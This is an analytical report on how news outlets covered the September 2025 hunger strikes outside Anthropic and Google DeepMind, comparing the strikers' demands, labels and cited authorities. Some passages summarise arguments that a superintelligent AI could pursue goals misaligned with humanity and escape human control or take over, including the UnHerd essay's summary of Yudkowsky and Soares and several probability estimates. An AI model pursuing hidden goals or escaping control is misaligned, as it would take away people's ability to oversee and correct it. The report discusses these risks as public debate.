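# Press coverage of the September 2025 hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the companies' responses

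## The three hunger strikes and what the strikers asked for

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi fasted for about seven days and Denys Sheremet for 16 outside Google DeepMind in London. All three were protesting against the race between AI companies to build ever more capable systems, which they believe could end human life. Reports in American and British outlets differ a good deal in how they describe the men, the danger and the demands.

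The men were referring to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Outlets define AGI differently, and some treat it as the same as superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Companies work towards both by building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Extinction risk here means the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people.

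Dario Amodei and other former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company makes the Claude models and says it has emphasised safety research alongside its commercial products, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, is the AI research lab of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its main models are called Gemini.

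### The men and the dates

Reichstadter, who was 45, had protested over other causes before AI. According to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he fasted for two weeks in April 2022 outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County over climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In 2024 he co-founded Stop AI, a San Francisco group that uses civil disobedience to seek a ban on superintelligence, and he was facing trial over a protest at OpenAI's offices when the 2025 fast began. He had left Stop AI the month before, after internal disputes, so he was fasting on his own behalf and not the group's. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) introduced him as Stop AI's founder, so its readers could easily have missed this.

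Trazzi, a 29-year-old Frenchman, studied computer science and AI in Paris and then worked as an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay he dictated to a journalist, he said he had since moved into podcasts, short videos and a documentary about American AI policy. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* reported that Sheremet, a student, travelled from Amsterdam to join him.

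Reichstadter ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, on the evening of 31 August. After that he took water, electrolytes and vitamins. Sources disagree by a day about when he began his protest outside Anthropic. The San Francisco Standard and Morgan give 1 September. But Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, an interview for The Epoch Times, reports that he delivered a letter for Amodei on 2 September, and Reichstadter told Business Insider that he delivered it on the first day of the protest. The day counts also suggest 2 September. Zhou met him on the ninth day and photographed him on 10 September, while SFGate's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* counted Tuesday 9 September as the eighth.

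He probably stopped eating on 1 September and began his protest at the door on 2 September. He may have waited because 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday, when few employees would have been at the office to see him. Business Insider wrote that Sunday 7 September marked a week without food, which fits a count from his last meal. If the numbering on his sign started on 2 September, the thirtieth day was 1 October. A date calculated from "day 17" in a news report may therefore be off by one.

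Trazzi began his hunger strike on 5 September, according to ThePrint, and Business Insider reported that he was on his third day that Sunday. He said he was there to support Reichstadter, though Reichstadter told a reporter for Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* that he had not coordinated with the men in London.

Sources conflict more seriously on when Trazzi's fast ended. The technology news site Decrypt appears to put the end in the week of 22 September. The San Francisco Standard puts it on Thursday 11 September, when Trazzi announced on X that he was stopping on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the Standard quoted the announcement in a report published on 14 September, and Reichstadter had told a reporter two days earlier that Trazzi had stopped. By that date, the fast, which began on 5 September, lasted seven days.

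Sheremet said at the start that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. ThePrint reported that he stopped on 23 September after 16 days, which implies that he started on 8 September. That fits the other evidence fairly well. Business Insider knew of only two strikers on 7 September, and The San Francisco Standard described him as six days in a week later. So for most of his fast, Sheremet was the only person still refusing food outside DeepMind, though reports on "the London hunger strikers" tend not to make this clear.

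A fourth man, Samuel Shadrach, fasted in India and streamed it on YouTube. Shadrach, a 24-year-old graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, started about ten days after Reichstadter and committed to fasting for at least 18 days. He wanted governments to sign binding treaties, above all between the United States and China, to stop the development of superintelligence, and he did not protest outside any company's office.

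### A unilateral halt and a conditional pause

Reichstadter stated his demands in an opening statement, in the letter to Amodei and in interviews, and the versions differ. In the statement he called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and to repair the harm already done. He also asked them to do everything in their power to stop the race, and to make sure the public knew about the danger.

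The letter was more concrete. He told Business Insider that in it he had asked Amodei "to stop developing that technology" and to do all he could to end the race. There was also a fallback. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter told Zhou, then Amodei should meet him "face-to-face as a human being" and explain what gave him the right to put society in danger. By the second week he was giving The San Francisco Standard a list: Anthropic should stop endangering lives through AI development, it should use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and Amodei should explain why he believed he had the right to risk human lives. (Whether the letter reached Amodei is uncertain. One report has Reichstadter delivering it to Amodei's desk, another to a security guard in the lobby.)

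The first demand is that Anthropic stop developing frontier models, whatever its rivals do. This is less sweeping than a demand to end all AI, since Reichstadter thought that "great things could be done with very limited systems". But Anthropic would still have to give up the work that investors had just funded in a round that Futurism put at about $13 billion.

Reichstadter's fallback demand was much easier to meet. He told Futurism that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation", and The San Francisco Standard reported that he meant to continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. On those terms, Anthropic could have ended the fast with a conversation. The protest looks more hopeless than it was if a report omits the meeting, and milder if it omits the shutdown.

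In the longer term, he wanted a ban on developing advanced AI, and he suggested to Zhou that the world's superpowers agree to one. In Shadrach's interview, *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he said Stop AI was founded on the belief that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build. He contrasted this with Pause AI, a separate campaign group that wants no superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

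Trazzi, by contrast, asked for a conditional pause. Remmelt (2025), in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, reproduced his opening statement on the discussion forum LessWrong. It starts with the same broad appeal as Reichstadter's, to do everything possible to stop the race. Trazzi then asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". Sheremet made the same request in the same words.

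"This isn't about one lab unilaterally halting progress," Trazzi said in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*. His theory, he told Business Insider, was that if enough company leaders made such a promise in public, the promises would amount to a coordinated pause. His wording was inconsistent, though. In the opening statement he asked for a halt to the *development* of frontier models, but in both Business Insider pieces he spoke of not *releasing* them. The written version is the stronger demand, because a company could stop releasing models and still build more powerful ones in private. It is also the version Sheremet adopted, and the one by which press accounts should be judged.

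The difference between the two demands matters because the usual reply to one does not answer the other. AI companies have long responded to calls to stop by saying that someone less careful would carry on. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from experts, who said that no single company can credibly slow down on its own because it would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. That is an argument against a unilateral halt. Reichstadter responded that Amodei had no right to endanger other people's children, a moral claim that does not depend on what competitors might do. The argument does not apply to the conditional pause, which would take effect only if rivals paused too.

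Hassabis could have met Trazzi's and Sheremet's demand with one sentence. DeepMind would not have had to cancel any projects or give up any of its lead unless every other major developer agreed to stop too. He came close at Davos in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing. He answered "I think so", according to a Robert Wright newsletter quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Advocating a pause is weaker than committing DeepMind to one, but his answer suggests that he did not find the strikers' demand absurd.

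One could fairly object that the promise would have been nearly worthless, because the other companies were very unlikely to agree without pressure from governments. Hassabis might have done more good by asking governments to stop everyone. The phrase "all the other major AI companies" is also vague. In his essay Trazzi named only OpenAI and Anthropic alongside DeepMind, and neither he nor Sheremet said whether Chinese developers counted or who would check that anyone had stopped. Still, the request was designed to be easy to grant. A public promise of this kind takes away one company's reason for saying that the others would never agree, and refusing to make it calls for some explanation. DeepMind's response, or lack of one, therefore carries a different weight from Anthropic's, because declining to close down one's main line of work needs little explanation.

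### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The strikers usually cited people with better credentials rather than arguing from first principles that AI is dangerous. Above all, they cited the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that both chief executives had signed. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that priority alongside other risks to society as a whole, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

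The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the statement on 30 May 2023. Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so the signatures are good evidence of what these people were willing to endorse.

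The sentence they endorsed contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no date and no policy. The Center kept it short to open up discussion and to let experts who took the severe risks seriously see how many others did. Signing it did not mean agreeing to a pause. It is easy to confuse with a separate open letter from March 2023, whose signatories included Elon Musk, which did call for one.

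Retellings tend to overstate the sentence. The Center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Morgan writes that the chief executives acknowledged a risk "on par with" pandemics or nuclear war. Two problems can be priorities of the same order without being equally probable or equally bad. Sheremet instead exaggerated the number of signatories, writing that thousands of prize-winners, scientists and engineers had signed.

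Even on a strict reading, though, the sentence helps the strikers, because it shows that the heads of both companies had publicly treated extinction from AI as a real possibility while they were building the technology. A reporter could not simply present the fear as an obsession peculiar to the three strikers. The sentence gives less support to their demands, since someone can sign it and believe that the best way to reduce the risk is for a careful company to keep developing the most advanced AI. The condition in Trazzi's request would also have had to cover companies whose leaders had never signed. According to the press release, nobody from Meta's leadership had.

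### Questions to put to each report

A report's framing is its choice of labels, context and quoted authorities. This framing can mislead readers about the protest even when every date is right. Five questions make it possible to compare the framing of different reports.

- What does the reporter call the strikers? "Former AI safety researcher" and "activist" are both accurate for Trazzi, and they invite different degrees of trust. "Doomer", an often mocking label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe, settles the matter before the reader has heard an argument.
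- Which demand does the reporter give? A report on the London strike that leaves out the words "if all the other major AI companies agree" has turned a conditional pause into a unilateral halt, and has made the strikers easier to dismiss.
- Whose authority does the reporter cite for the risk? The danger may rest on the strikers' word alone, on outside scientists such as Hinton, or on the chief executives' own signatures. Only the last puts the companies' conduct beside their stated beliefs.
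- Does the reporter quote a sceptic, meaning someone who doubts that AGI is near or that it would be so dangerous? Without one, readers may take a contested claim for a settled one. A mocking aside from the writer is no substitute, because it gives the reader no reasons.
- What does the reporter write about the company's reply? "Did not immediately respond" means that no answer came before publication, which is less than a refusal. Some reports carry no sign that anyone asked.

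## Reports based on interviews with the strikers

In the first two and a half weeks of the San Francisco fast, six outlets published interviews with at least one of the strikers: Business Insider, SFGate, Futurism, The San Francisco Standard, The Epoch Times and The Verge. Reichstadter gave most of the interviews. Business Insider also spoke to Trazzi, and the Standard spoke to Sheremet. *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi's post announcing his 22-minute documentary, also mentions coverage by The Telegraph and Sky News.

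Futurism's first article, Joe Wilkins's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, appeared on about 4 September and took Reichstadter's words from his online statement. The only person who spoke to Futurism for it was Kim Crawley, a cybersecurity researcher who founded StopGenAI, a separate campaign against generative AI. Business Insider published a news story and a first-person essay by Trazzi on about 7 September. SFGate's reporter found Reichstadter outside Anthropic on 9 September. Wilkins then interviewed him for Futurism's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. The Standard's report appeared on 14 September and Zhou's, in The Epoch Times, on 15 September. Hayden Field's report for The Verge appeared around the seventeenth day.

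The news articles published up to 15 September described the men, their demands and the danger as follows.

| Article | Label for the strikers | Demand | Authority for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins, Futurism, day three | "Anti-AI activist" | Stop "reckless actions" | Unnamed experts, cited by Reichstadter |
| Business Insider, about 7 September | Activists; Trazzi also a former AI safety researcher | Halt AI development (summary); conditional pause (Trazzi's quote) | Hinton, Musk, and Amodei on jobs |
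| SFGate, day eight | "Man" (headline) | A shutdown or an explanation from Amodei | Reichstadter's own argument |
| Wilkins, Futurism, day nine | "Anti-AGI protester" | Stop work or explain | Reichstadter's own argument |
| The San Francisco Standard, 14 September | Activists; Trazzi also a former AI researcher | Conditional pause, then Reichstadter's three demands | Hinton, and the 2023 statement that Amodei signed |
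| Zhou, The Epoch Times, 15 September | Former jewellery business owner | Stop development, or meet him; a global ban | Musk, OpenAI, and Anthropic's report on misuse |

### Labels and sympathy

Business Insider called Trazzi "another activist" in the bullet points at the top of its article and a "former AI safety researcher" further down. Someone who read only the bullet points would not have learned that he had worked on the problem he was protesting about.

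In its first headline, Futurism called Reichstadter an "anti-AI activist," a poor description because he objected to general, superhuman systems and saw value in limited ones. Its second headline used "anti-AGI protester," which was much more accurate.

The reporters who met Reichstadter gave more detail about his past. SFGate reported that he first learned about the risks of AGI around 2000, while studying maths and physics, and later ran a jewellery business. This makes it harder to dismiss his fear as a reaction to ChatGPT. Zhou wrote that Reichstadter had put a 20-year career on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people. Morgan, who interviewed him some months after the strike, wrote that he first came to the city in 2024, which fits better with the founding of Stop AI that year.

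SFGate's headline also contrasted a man without food with a company worth $183 billion. The reporter described Reichstadter sympathetically, hunched in a rollator (a wheeled walking frame) and drinking water that a construction worker from Anthropic's building had given him. The contrast in money is relevant because he was asking the company to give up the work behind that valuation, but neither the valuation nor his physical state shows whether AI is dangerous.

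Business Insider's opening line was cooler in tone, describing the "desperation" of people trying to stop AI, a word that could suggest either the size of the threat or the state of the protesters. Still, none of the articles in Business Insider, Futurism, the Standard or The Epoch Times called the men doomers or treated the fast as a joke.

### Confusing the two demands

Business Insider and the Standard both confused the unilateral halt with the conditional pause, in opposite directions.

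In its summary, Business Insider wrote that Reichstadter and Trazzi "are demanding AI companies halt AI development", and the caption under Trazzi's photograph repeated this. But the only request the story quoted from Trazzi was that Hassabis promise to hold back new frontier models if rival companies did the same. The summary left out this condition and widened the halt from frontier models to AI in general. The error probably mattered, since many people read only the top of a news story. Trazzi's essay on the same site included the full condition.

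The Standard understated Reichstadter's demand. "Like Reichstadter," it wrote of Trazzi, "he's asking DeepMind to halt development if other companies similarly pause". Reichstadter had made no such offer to Anthropic, and the same article later listed his three demands with no condition attached, which contradicted the comparison. The headline overstated what the strikers wanted by describing them as "calling for an end to AI".

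SFGate, Zhou and Wilkins's day-nine article were all more reliable on this point. They concentrated on Reichstadter, so they had only one set of demands to explain. All three reported that he wanted a shutdown or, failing that, an explanation from Amodei. Zhou also reported that he wanted an international agreement in the longer term. Without that detail, a shutdown at one company would seem to be his whole plan.

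### Jobs, weapons and extinction

Reichstadter gave reporters several reasons for thinking advanced AI is dangerous. He told Wilkins that systems better than people "in every important respect" would be a new class of danger, and that no company had a practical roadmap for controlling them. He told SFGate that rogue actors could use AI to make extremely deadly biological weapons, and that AI could gradually displace people from governments and other institutions and use up the resources people need to survive. He told Zhou that safeguards on a model able to design biological weapons would fail because somebody would find a way around them.

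The reporters also cited authorities of their own, who often supported a different claim. Business Insider quoted Hinton's remark that many people at big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly". The remark is relevant, but it concerns executives' candour and gives no reason to expect catastrophe. Business Insider then cited Amodei's forecast that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Mass unemployment would be a serious harm, but someone could accept that forecast and still think human extinction absurd. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Amodei had signed, would have been a much better choice.

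At least some of Zhou's supporting evidence concerned harm from an existing model. On 27 August Anthropic itself had reported that criminals used Claude in large-scale hacking and extortion against 17 organisations, including health care companies and emergency services. This lends some support to Reichstadter's point about safeguards, but it provides little evidence about whether a future system would escape human control. On that question, Zhou cited Musk and a February 2023 document in which OpenAI warned that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, "could cause grievous harm to the world".

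The Standard cited the 2023 statement, named Amodei as a signatory, and quoted Reichstadter's complaint that Anthropic was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". Readers could see from this that Reichstadter and Amodei agreed about more than the protest might suggest.

Field's report in The Verge also noted that in 2023 Amodei had put the chance of a catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent. Without that figure, a reader of the signed statement could have supposed he meant a chance of something like one in a million.

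On 17 September, while Reichstadter was still fasting, Amodei made a similar remark to an audience in Washington. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance of their going really, really well at 75 percent. He was answering a question about his "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, a term he said he hated.

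Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's phrase, "really, really badly", was vaguer and could cover outcomes that most people survive. He also did not derive his estimate from data. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that inside a lab, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, though hardly anybody outside one would board a plane at those odds. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but very good evidence that Amodei thought he was taking part in something with a substantial chance of ending terribly, which is what Reichstadter wanted him to justify.

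### Scholars who thought AGI was decades away

Wilkins's day-three article contains the most direct challenge to the strikers' claims, though he seems not to have meant it as one. After quoting Reichstadter's call for the race to stop, he continued with "Indeed" and reported that scholars of policy and technology thought AGI was probably decades off, if it ever came. These scholars, whom he did not name in the text, argued that the talk of a race was a calculated campaign by technology companies to keep investors interested, frighten regulators into submission and win defence contracts.

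The "indeed" is misplaced, because the scholars' view undercuts Reichstadter's. He thought the companies were close to building something lethal, while the scholars thought they were exaggerating. If the scholars were right, the emergency he described did not exist, and his warnings helped the companies' sales pitch. The companies could be both exaggerating and dangerous, but Wilkins, who plainly sided with the protest, used both criticisms without explaining how they fit together.

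Six days later, in his day-nine article, Wilkins gave a very different timetable and did not mention the scholars again. He reported that Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected AGI as early as 2027 or 2028, followed by unemployment of at least 20 percent. He also noted that Amodei had called AGI a "marketing term". Amodei was objecting to the word, but he still expected human-level AI and had predicted that it would relieve mass poverty and cure most mental illness.

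The view that AGI was decades away was respectable in September 2025 but became harder to defend in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January Amodei warned of an imminent danger from superhuman AI and wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". The scholars' point about motive still applies, since his company benefits from seeming close to AGI. When a senior Anthropic researcher warned publicly of human extinction in September 2026, weeks before the company was due to go public, many people called the warning either a blunder or marketing. But Axios was right that AI had by then made "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking ability and speeding up AI research, and a reporter could not now present "decades away" as scholars' settled view.

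Business Insider expressed doubt only by describing AGI as "still theoretical". The description was accurate at the time, but it does not count against Reichstadter's argument, because he wanted to stop AGI before anyone built it. A reader could still have taken the phrase to mean that AGI was remote or fanciful.

Zhou came closest to quoting a named sceptic, by reusing a quotation from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, had told the magazine that a future AI might be dangerous because it was clever enough to outfox people, "but that's not the current state of affairs". Many of the articles would have benefited from this distinction between current and future systems.

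Business Insider, Futurism, the Standard and The Epoch Times quoted no interviews of their own with independent experts on AI risk, who could have said which of the strikers' claims most researchers would accept. Business Insider quoted Hinton from a podcast. Futurism interviewed Crawley, who has technical credentials, but she was running her own campaign and spoke about employers who want to "eliminate paying humans". The Standard interviewed Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had become worried about AI about three months earlier, after meeting Reichstadter.

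### Reichstadter's tie to Stop AI

The reports also differ on whether Reichstadter was acting for an organisation. Business Insider called him "the founder of Stop AI" and quoted the group's description of its aims. Wilkins wrote on day three that Reichstadter was fasting "as part of" the group. The text of Wilkins's day-nine report did not mention the group, though Futurism credited the picture partly to StopAI. The Standard and Zhou did not mention the group.

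"Founder" is nearly right. In a press release of 24 July 2025, Stop AI (2025) listed him as one of three co-founders, with Derek Allen and Sam Kirchner. "As part of" is probably wrong, because Morgan dates his departure from Stop AI to August. The mistake was easy to make, since the July press release named him as a contact and he had left only weeks earlier. He was still recommending Stop AI's website to viewers when Shadrach interviewed him on day 16.

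How Reichstadter left Stop AI is less clear than Morgan's account suggests. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported a post in which the group said it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner in 2025. Stop AI published the post in April 2026, days after somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home, when it had good reason to distance itself from its early leaders. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group in November 2025 and then disappeared. The post mentioned both removals in one sentence, which made them look like one event, but by Morgan's dates Reichstadter had left about three months before the alleged assault. Whether he resigned or the group removed him, he was most likely no longer a member when he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic.

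The striker's recent falling-out with his group affects how a reader interprets his fast. A hunger strike by a campaign group is partly a publicity operation, with other people to plan it and speak for it. His was a more solitary act, and it is weaker evidence of what other opponents of AI think.

Those opponents disagreed with one another, and Field's article in The Verge described a divided AI safety community. Some of the division was over tactics. Holly Elmore, who leads Pause AI US, told Goldman that she had "kicked out" Stop AI's founders, who wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Trazzi recalls in his post about the documentary that, during the London fast, he answered a sceptical comment from Mikhail Samin by saying he was fairly confident the strike would do more good than harm. Business Insider and Futurism presented only two sides, the protesters and the companies.

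### The strikers' reasons and the truth of their claims

The interviews are good evidence of why the men fasted. Reichstadter told at least four reporters separately, in nearly the same words, that Amodei should either stop or explain himself. They are unlikely to have all misunderstood him in the same way. He spoke repeatedly of his two children, and told Shadrach that he could not live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster".

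The Standard describes a video call in which Reichstadter advised Sheremet on what to take while fasting, then told him the story of Sodom and Gomorrah, in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. He was talking about the employees he hoped to reach and how few of them might be enough, though the story makes him sound like a street preacher when quoted out of context.

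Shadrach's interview of about an hour covers why Reichstadter thought a hunger strike would work in more detail than the news reports do, although Shadrach was fasting himself and was hardly a neutral questioner. Reichstadter compared his protest with the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where the arrest of thousands of schoolchildren changed public opinion and, in his view, led directly to the Civil Rights Act. One part of the interview is titled "Courage, not rational argument". On that theory, success depended on strangers being moved by what he was willing to suffer, and press coverage was a large part of the plan.

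The articles in Business Insider, Futurism, the Standard and The Epoch Times do not record any reporter asking him the obvious question of what good it would do for Anthropic to stop if its rivals carried on.

Interviews with the strikers could not show whether AI was as dangerous as they believed. Going without food for weeks is strong evidence of sincerity, but sincere people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. Trazzi's background in AI safety gave his judgement some weight, though he was one former researcher, and researchers in that field disagree about the risks.

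Reichstadter's claim that no company had a practical plan for controlling AI more capable than people was easier to check than his others. Wilkins printed it on day nine without asking anyone at Anthropic or elsewhere whether it was true. A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and was in a position to know, agreed with Reichstadter, saying publicly that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that he also put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, though that figure is one researcher's judgement.

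## Headlines, rewrites and commentary

Reporters who met the strikers mostly wrote about them respectfully. Headline writers and commentators mocked them more often, and sites that rewrote other people's stories introduced new errors.

### "Doom prophets" and an "AI doomer"

The Telegraph headlined its story "Anti-AI Doom Prophets Launch Hunger Strike Outside Google", according to Murrell's (2025) blog post *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley*, which also quotes a paragraph by the article's writer, Matthew Field. The phrase "doom prophets" brings to mind men with sandwich boards predicting the end of the world, whom readers would expect to be wrong.

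Field's paragraph is much more serious than the headline. He wrote that Hassabis and other technology leaders had themselves repeatedly spoken of AI's potential risks to mankind, and that Hassabis and Altman had signed the 2023 statement. Yet these leaders had also moved to invest "hundreds of billions in new AI models". Newspaper reporters don't usually write their own headlines, so Field may not have chosen the headline's label.

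Field wrote that AI leaders had "actively encouraged these fears" since the launch of ChatGPT, while the investment added trillions of dollars to the value of their companies. Readers might conclude either that the executives were knowingly taking a terrible risk, which was Reichstadter's view, or that talk of extinction was salesmanship and the strikers had fallen for it. The 2023 statement covers extinction from AI by any route, including people using AI to make weapons. Field wrote that it was about "rogue AI", a term it does not use.

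Murrell also quotes Reichstadter as saying of the technology leaders, "In reality, they're trying to kill you and your family." As a claim about their motives, this is almost certainly false. It also goes well beyond his statement to The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic was putting his life at risk. Quotes like this make it easy to write a "doom prophet" headline.

Murrell herself said that "experts are skeptical" about AI wiping people out, and that job losses, surveillance and biased systems might be better reasons to protest. She named no experts. "Experts disagree" would have been accurate, since Hinton and Bengio had both signed the statement on extinction risk.

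Decrypt put "AI doomer" in its headline. Reichstadter did think catastrophe was likely, so the label is not exactly false, but it encourages readers to discount him before they know what he asked for. Decrypt also gave his age as 56, while Business Insider and Morgan both said 45. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Reichstadter told SFGate that he learned about the risks of AGI as a student around 2000, when a man now 56 would have been about 31. The mistake is another reason to distrust Decrypt's late date for the end of Trazzi's fast.

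### UnHerd's jokes and its argument

UnHerd, a British opinion site, published an essay on 16 September 2025 that mocked Trazzi and then largely agreed with him. The writer joked that tweeting about a hunger strike on its first day was "a grandiose way of saying 'I skipped breakfast'". The writer also mocked Trazzi for giving up when doctors told him the strike was dangerous, because the writer thought danger was the point of a hunger strike.

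After the jokes, the writer conceded that if the protesters believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they were, if anything, "underreacting". The writer also saw a real chance of this, and so "should really be applauding them, not sneering".

Most of the essay is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. The writer summarised their argument roughly as follows:

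- A superintelligent AI would have as much power over people as people have over chimpanzees, which humans have nearly driven extinct without meaning to.
- Engineers cannot read an AI's goals from the billions of numbers inside it, much as biologists cannot read a person's character from DNA.
- Training shapes an AI's goals only loosely. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and the result was a species that invented contraception.
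- The first superintelligence has to be safe the first time anyone runs it, because nobody would survive to correct a fatal mistake. Engineers can test weaker systems, but the results may not carry over.

Unlike most of the news reports, the essay also named sceptics and gave their reasons. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks training is much more like human learning than like evolution, and that engineers are therefore unlikely to instil alien goals by accident. He and his colleague Nora Belrose put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. The blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself a "boring moderate", puts the chance that AI kills everyone at under 25 percent.

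The writer thought Yudkowsky and Soares were too confident, but asked who would play Russian roulette even with a 100-chamber revolver. The writer called a 25 percent risk "at least three orders of magnitude too high" to accept. That implies a limit of about one in 4,000, and the optimists' estimate of 1 percent is 40 times higher.

These estimates are not measurements, but they make a reasonable case for caution, since even the people who think AI is easy to control put the risk higher than anyone would accept on a flight. But the essay went from "the danger is real" to "the strikers are not overreacting" without addressing whether a hunger strike would reduce the danger, which it might not do even if the strikers are right about the threat.

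The jokes also depended on leaving out facts about the strikes. Trazzi stopped after fainting, and Sheremet was still refusing food outside DeepMind on the day the essay appeared. The writer mentioned only one London striker and ended by imagining that he had "got peckish and gone home for a snack".

The writer ends the essay by wishing that Amodei, Hassabis or Altman would write a chapter-by-chapter reply to the book, and complaining that Amodei had apparently never explained why he was confident that the risks were worth taking. Reichstadter had been sitting outside Anthropic for two weeks asking for that explanation. The essay does not mention this or the condition in Trazzi's request, and describes the aim of both protests simply as stopping companies from building superintelligence.

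### Rewrites of the Business Insider story

Other sites could rewrite Business Insider's 7 September story without interviewing anyone. The British site UNILAD Tech ran a version. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, by a staff writer who posts as midian182 on the technology site TechSpot, opened with the tag "WTF?!" and credited Business Insider for the interviews.

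Apart from the tag, the TechSpot article was fairly careful. It explained the difference between AGI and superintelligence, quoted Reichstadter's online statement at length and gave Trazzi's condition in full. But its introduction reduced both men's demands to "a pause in development", where Business Insider's summary had reduced them to a halt. TechSpot also repeated the out-of-date claim that Reichstadter "is the founder of Stop AI".

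TechSpot chose a poor authority to cite. Its writer, midian182, left out Hinton's remark about executives who downplay the risk and instead cited the March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,100 people asked for a six-month pause in training advanced AI. The article named Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories but nobody who ran Anthropic or DeepMind, so readers did not learn that Amodei and Hassabis had signed a warning about extinction.

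A version on the site Gadget Review was less accurate. Landes, in *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*, told readers that the men were "Literally Starving Themselves to Stop AI Development". The summary combined the 1,100 signatures with Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, which Business Insider had also used. It described two protesters entering the second week of "water-only" hunger strikes. Reichstadter was also taking electrolytes and vitamins, and Trazzi stopped on his seventh day, so he never had a second week. (Gadget Review tells its readers that AI helps to shape its content. Whether AI had anything to do with these mistakes is unclear.)

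Rewrites like these make a story look better confirmed than it is. The quotations from Reichstadter and Trazzi came from one set of interviews and from statements the men had posted, but a reader who saw the story on three sites might have assumed that three reporters had spoken to them. The rewrites also brought the strikes to people who would never have opened Business Insider, which mattered to Trazzi because he was counting on publicity.

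### How much British coverage there was

Trazzi named The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News when he announced his documentary. He added Le Monde in his funding application for the film, *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*. His word is decent evidence that Sky News covered the London strike, but he did not describe the broadcast, so his account doesn't show how long the item was or whether it explained the conditional pause.

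Neither list includes the BBC, the Guardian or the Times. Trazzi had good reason to mention them, particularly when he was asking for money, so they probably gave the strike little or no coverage. But the lists were only examples, and he could have missed a short item. The Associated Press, a news agency that supplies footage to broadcasters, filmed Sheremet in London on 20 September, so at least by the end, broadcasters were not held back by a lack of pictures.

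British newspapers seem to have given little coverage to the protest at Google DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI company, but they also gave little to a much larger hunger strike later that year. In *The UK media's silence on the Palestine Action activists' hunger strikes*, Cammaerts (2025), a professor at the London School of Economics, searched a newspaper archive for reports on prisoners from Palestine Action, a protest group that the government had banned. He found 12 mentions in mainstream British newspapers between 20 October and 10 December 2025. The Guardian had four, while the Times, the Sun, the Daily Express and the Financial Times had none. Eight prisoners were refusing food when he wrote, and two others had recently stopped. He called it the largest hunger strike in Britain since the IRA prisoners' strikes of 1980 and 1981.

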